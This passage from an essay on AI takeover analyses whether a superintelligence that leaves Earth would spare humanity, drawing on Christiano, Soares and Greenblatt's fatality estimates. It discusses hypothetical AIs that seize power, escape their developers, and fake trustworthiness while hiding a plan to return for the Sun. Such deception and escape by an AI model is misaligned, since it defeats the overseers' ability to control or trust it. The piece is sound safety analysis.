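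But if the superintelligence had no such wish and ran no risk, it would take Earth for even a tiny gain. The paper accepts that its approach would not restrain an AI that was nearly certain to win. So Yudkowsky and Soares are right about a machine with no reason to hold back. Their argument is much weaker if the machine has even a small reason, because if its aim is almost satisfied already, the little it would gain from taking Earth may not outweigh that reason.

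An AI with a mixture of aims can also become more dangerous when some of them are satisfied. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AI systems what they want when that is easy to provide, such as a high score for their work. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control, warns that this could backfire. If 90% of an AI's motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is a wish for power, then once the 90% is satisfied, the wish for power drives its behavior. On Earth, the AI might still behave well for fear that its developers would take away what they give it, but they couldn't do that after it left.

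Developers would also need to know what a system wants before letting it go. When a Redwood author tried a procedure for finding this out on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, the model mostly denied having preferences of its own. In one of two attempts, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for finishing the task. Two attempts are too few to show much, and the author doubts that such answers can be taken at face value.

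### How cheap it would be to spare people

In a reply to Soares, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, guesses that a superintelligence would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people. The main drawback of sparing them would be delay. If the machine built as fast as it could, it would ruin the climate and kill many people as a side effect. Christiano thinks this danger is much more important than the danger from a Dyson sphere. To keep Earth livable, the machine would have to slow down, probably by "more like a month than a year".

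By a rough calculation, delaying departure by a month would put very little of the universe out of reach. Because the universe is expanding, a civilisation that spread from Earth at nearly the speed of light could only ever reach galaxies that are now within about 16 billion light-years. If it left a year late, it would lose roughly the outermost light-year of that sphere. A sphere's volume is proportional to the cube of its radius, so the loss would be about 3/(16 billion), or two ten-billionths, of the volume. A month's delay would lose a twelfth of that, which is between a billionth and a trillionth.

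Because sparing people would take so small a share of an AI's resources, a very slight concern for them might be enough to save them. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and that humanity would willingly spend far more than that on all sorts of causes, including the good treatment of fictional characters. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy, as people's are, and thinks it would probably care at least slightly about the civilisation that made it. It might therefore want people to survive, but it might also want them gone. At the time, he put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%, and criticised Soares for writing as though it were near 99% and for not explaining why it was above 1%.

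Soares agrees that an AI might well care a little about something like people. But he expects it to create a version of humanity that it liked better, much as people who wanted to preserve nature might redesign it so that animals no longer suffered. Christiano replies that when people find that others hate their help, they normally try something else. This is usually true of people, but nobody knows whether a superintelligence would do the same.

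They also disagree about what it means to care slightly. An AI might set aside a billionth of whatever it has for people, in which case it could spare them however much it acquires. Or it might put a fixed value on people and compare that with what else it could have. If about four billion galaxies are within reach, each with a hundred billion stars, the AI would lose about six billion stars by waiting a month. An AI that valued humanity as highly as a thousand stars could still decide not to wait. Christiano's argument therefore works only for the first kind of caring.

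### Greenblatt's numbers

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tried to put a number on each step. He assumes that AI systems have gone badly against their developers' intentions and seized practically all power, and he asks how many people would then die. Like Christiano, he thinks the machines could keep people alive by delaying their expansion, probably by less than a month and very probably by less than a year.

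He begins with the damage from industry. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight reason to keep people alive. It might care about them, or expect a reward from someone who does, such as an alien civilisation it meets later. He then allows about a 20% chance that a slight reason would not be enough, which leaves a chance of roughly 70% that people are safe from industry. He raises this a little because the AI might have a strong reason to spare people, or might not want to expand quickly. This gives a 25% chance that industry kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

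He then adds two other causes of death.

| Cause | Deaths on a large scale | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance | 15% chance |
| An AI that wants to kill people or alter them drastically | 8% chance | 4% chance |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people, on average | 5% chance |

In total, he estimates a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, which adds roughly another 25% of humanity to the expected deaths. The sum is about half of everyone now alive.

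A slight reason to spare people might not be enough in three situations. One is that the AI is impatient. If it valued everything 10% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the value of what it wanted by nearly 1%, millions of times more than a billionth. Greenblatt notes that such an AI would also care less about taking over and be more likely to accept a deal from people.

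Another danger is a race between several AIs. A delay of a few days would barely set back machines as a group, but it could make one of them lose the war. Christiano considered this the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares expects one AI to get so far ahead that no long struggle takes place.

Finally, the AI might neglect to keep Earth habitable, just as people and organisations often neglect small, easy goals that have little to do with their main work.

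Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. His numbers are personal judgements, and the result depends heavily on his 85% chance that an AI would care at least a little. One reader put that chance at 10–15% at most. This reader gave about 1% to preferences left over from training, 1% to deals with humans in other branches of reality, and 5–10% to aliens who might pay for living humans. Replacing 85% with 12%, with the rest of that step unchanged, lowers the chance that people are safe from industry from about 70% to about 10%. Greenblatt later raised his own estimate of the chance that industry would kill most people to about 35%.

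His estimates also concern whether people survive, not whether Earth stays habitable. He notes that an AI with only a slight concern for people might boil the oceans and keep everyone in shelters, or upload them, which he does not count as death if they would accept it on reflection. He thinks preserving Earth would probably still take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources, while keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth. Earth is therefore less likely to stay habitable after a takeover than people are to survive.

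### Leaving by agreement

Owners who agreed to let a superintelligence leave would not be fighting it, so most of the deaths that Greenblatt attributes to the takeover itself need not happen. They could also set terms while they still had some control. For example, they could send a small seed factory to the Moon or an asteroid and require the superintelligence to do all its building there. In a later discussion, Greenblatt guessed that a machine that did more of its growing in space to avoid destroying Earth would be delayed by less than three years, and probably less than one.

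The machine could even leave people the whole solar system. If it travelled to the nearest star, just over four light-years away, before it built anything large, the delay would reduce what it could eventually reach by slightly less than a billionth. Giving up the Sun would be a far smaller loss, one star out of about 4 × 10²⁰ within its reach. A machine that cared about people in the way Christiano describes might accept these losses.

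But the owners could enforce these terms only while the machine was weak. Once it was too powerful for them to control, it would keep its promise only if it still had its own reasons to. A machine that planned to come back for the Sun would have reason to accept the terms and hide its plan, so its agreement is weak evidence that people would be safe. The owners would presumably release only a machine they trusted, but they might trust it because it was good at seeming trustworthy.

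Even if a departed superintelligence kept its promise to spare Earth, its copies might not. If they competed with one another as they spread, a copy that accepted even a short delay to spare Earth could lose to one that didn't.

### The next machine

If the first superintelligence left, harmed nobody and never came back, its builders would have spent a fortune and gained nothing. Yudkowsky imagines that OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and didn't bother anyone. OpenAI would consider it a failure and build another, and if OpenAI stopped, a competitor would continue.

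Each new superintelligence would bring another risk of harm to Earth. If each had a 90% chance of leaving Earth unharmed, independently of the others, the chance that seven in a row did so would be 48%. Developers would try to prevent the next one from leaving, since they want it to work for them. After several attempts, they would end up with one that stayed, either because they could hold it or because it wanted something on Earth. If it wanted the resources of the solar system, it might come into conflict with one that had left.

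*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) partly answers the claim that companies will always replace an unambitious machine. It argues that a system that gains little from great wealth could be about as useful as one that wants everything, because developers could pay it to work. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the $394 in the earlier example equals wages of about 10 cents a day. If the paper is right, a company could profit from a machine with modest wants and would have less reason to replace it, but only if the machine stayed and did the work.

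A departing machine could reduce the incentive to replace it by sending discoveries home, as the robots in Moravec's seed colonies did. Its former owners might then be content, but their competitors would get nothing unless it sent the discoveries to everyone. Even then, some people would want a superintelligence of their own for military power. The machine could also stop people from building a successor, but that would leave them under its control.

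Otherwise, people would have to stop themselves from building more superintelligences. Yudkowsky proposes an international treaty that shuts down their development everywhere. After a superintelligence left, such a treaty would need the same inspections and agreement between rivals as one signed before the first machine existed, and more people would know how to build a superintelligence. If countries could keep the treaty then, they could probably have kept it beforehand and avoided the risk of the departure. Letting a superintelligence go therefore makes most sense when one already exists, or for people who want it to exist for its own sake.
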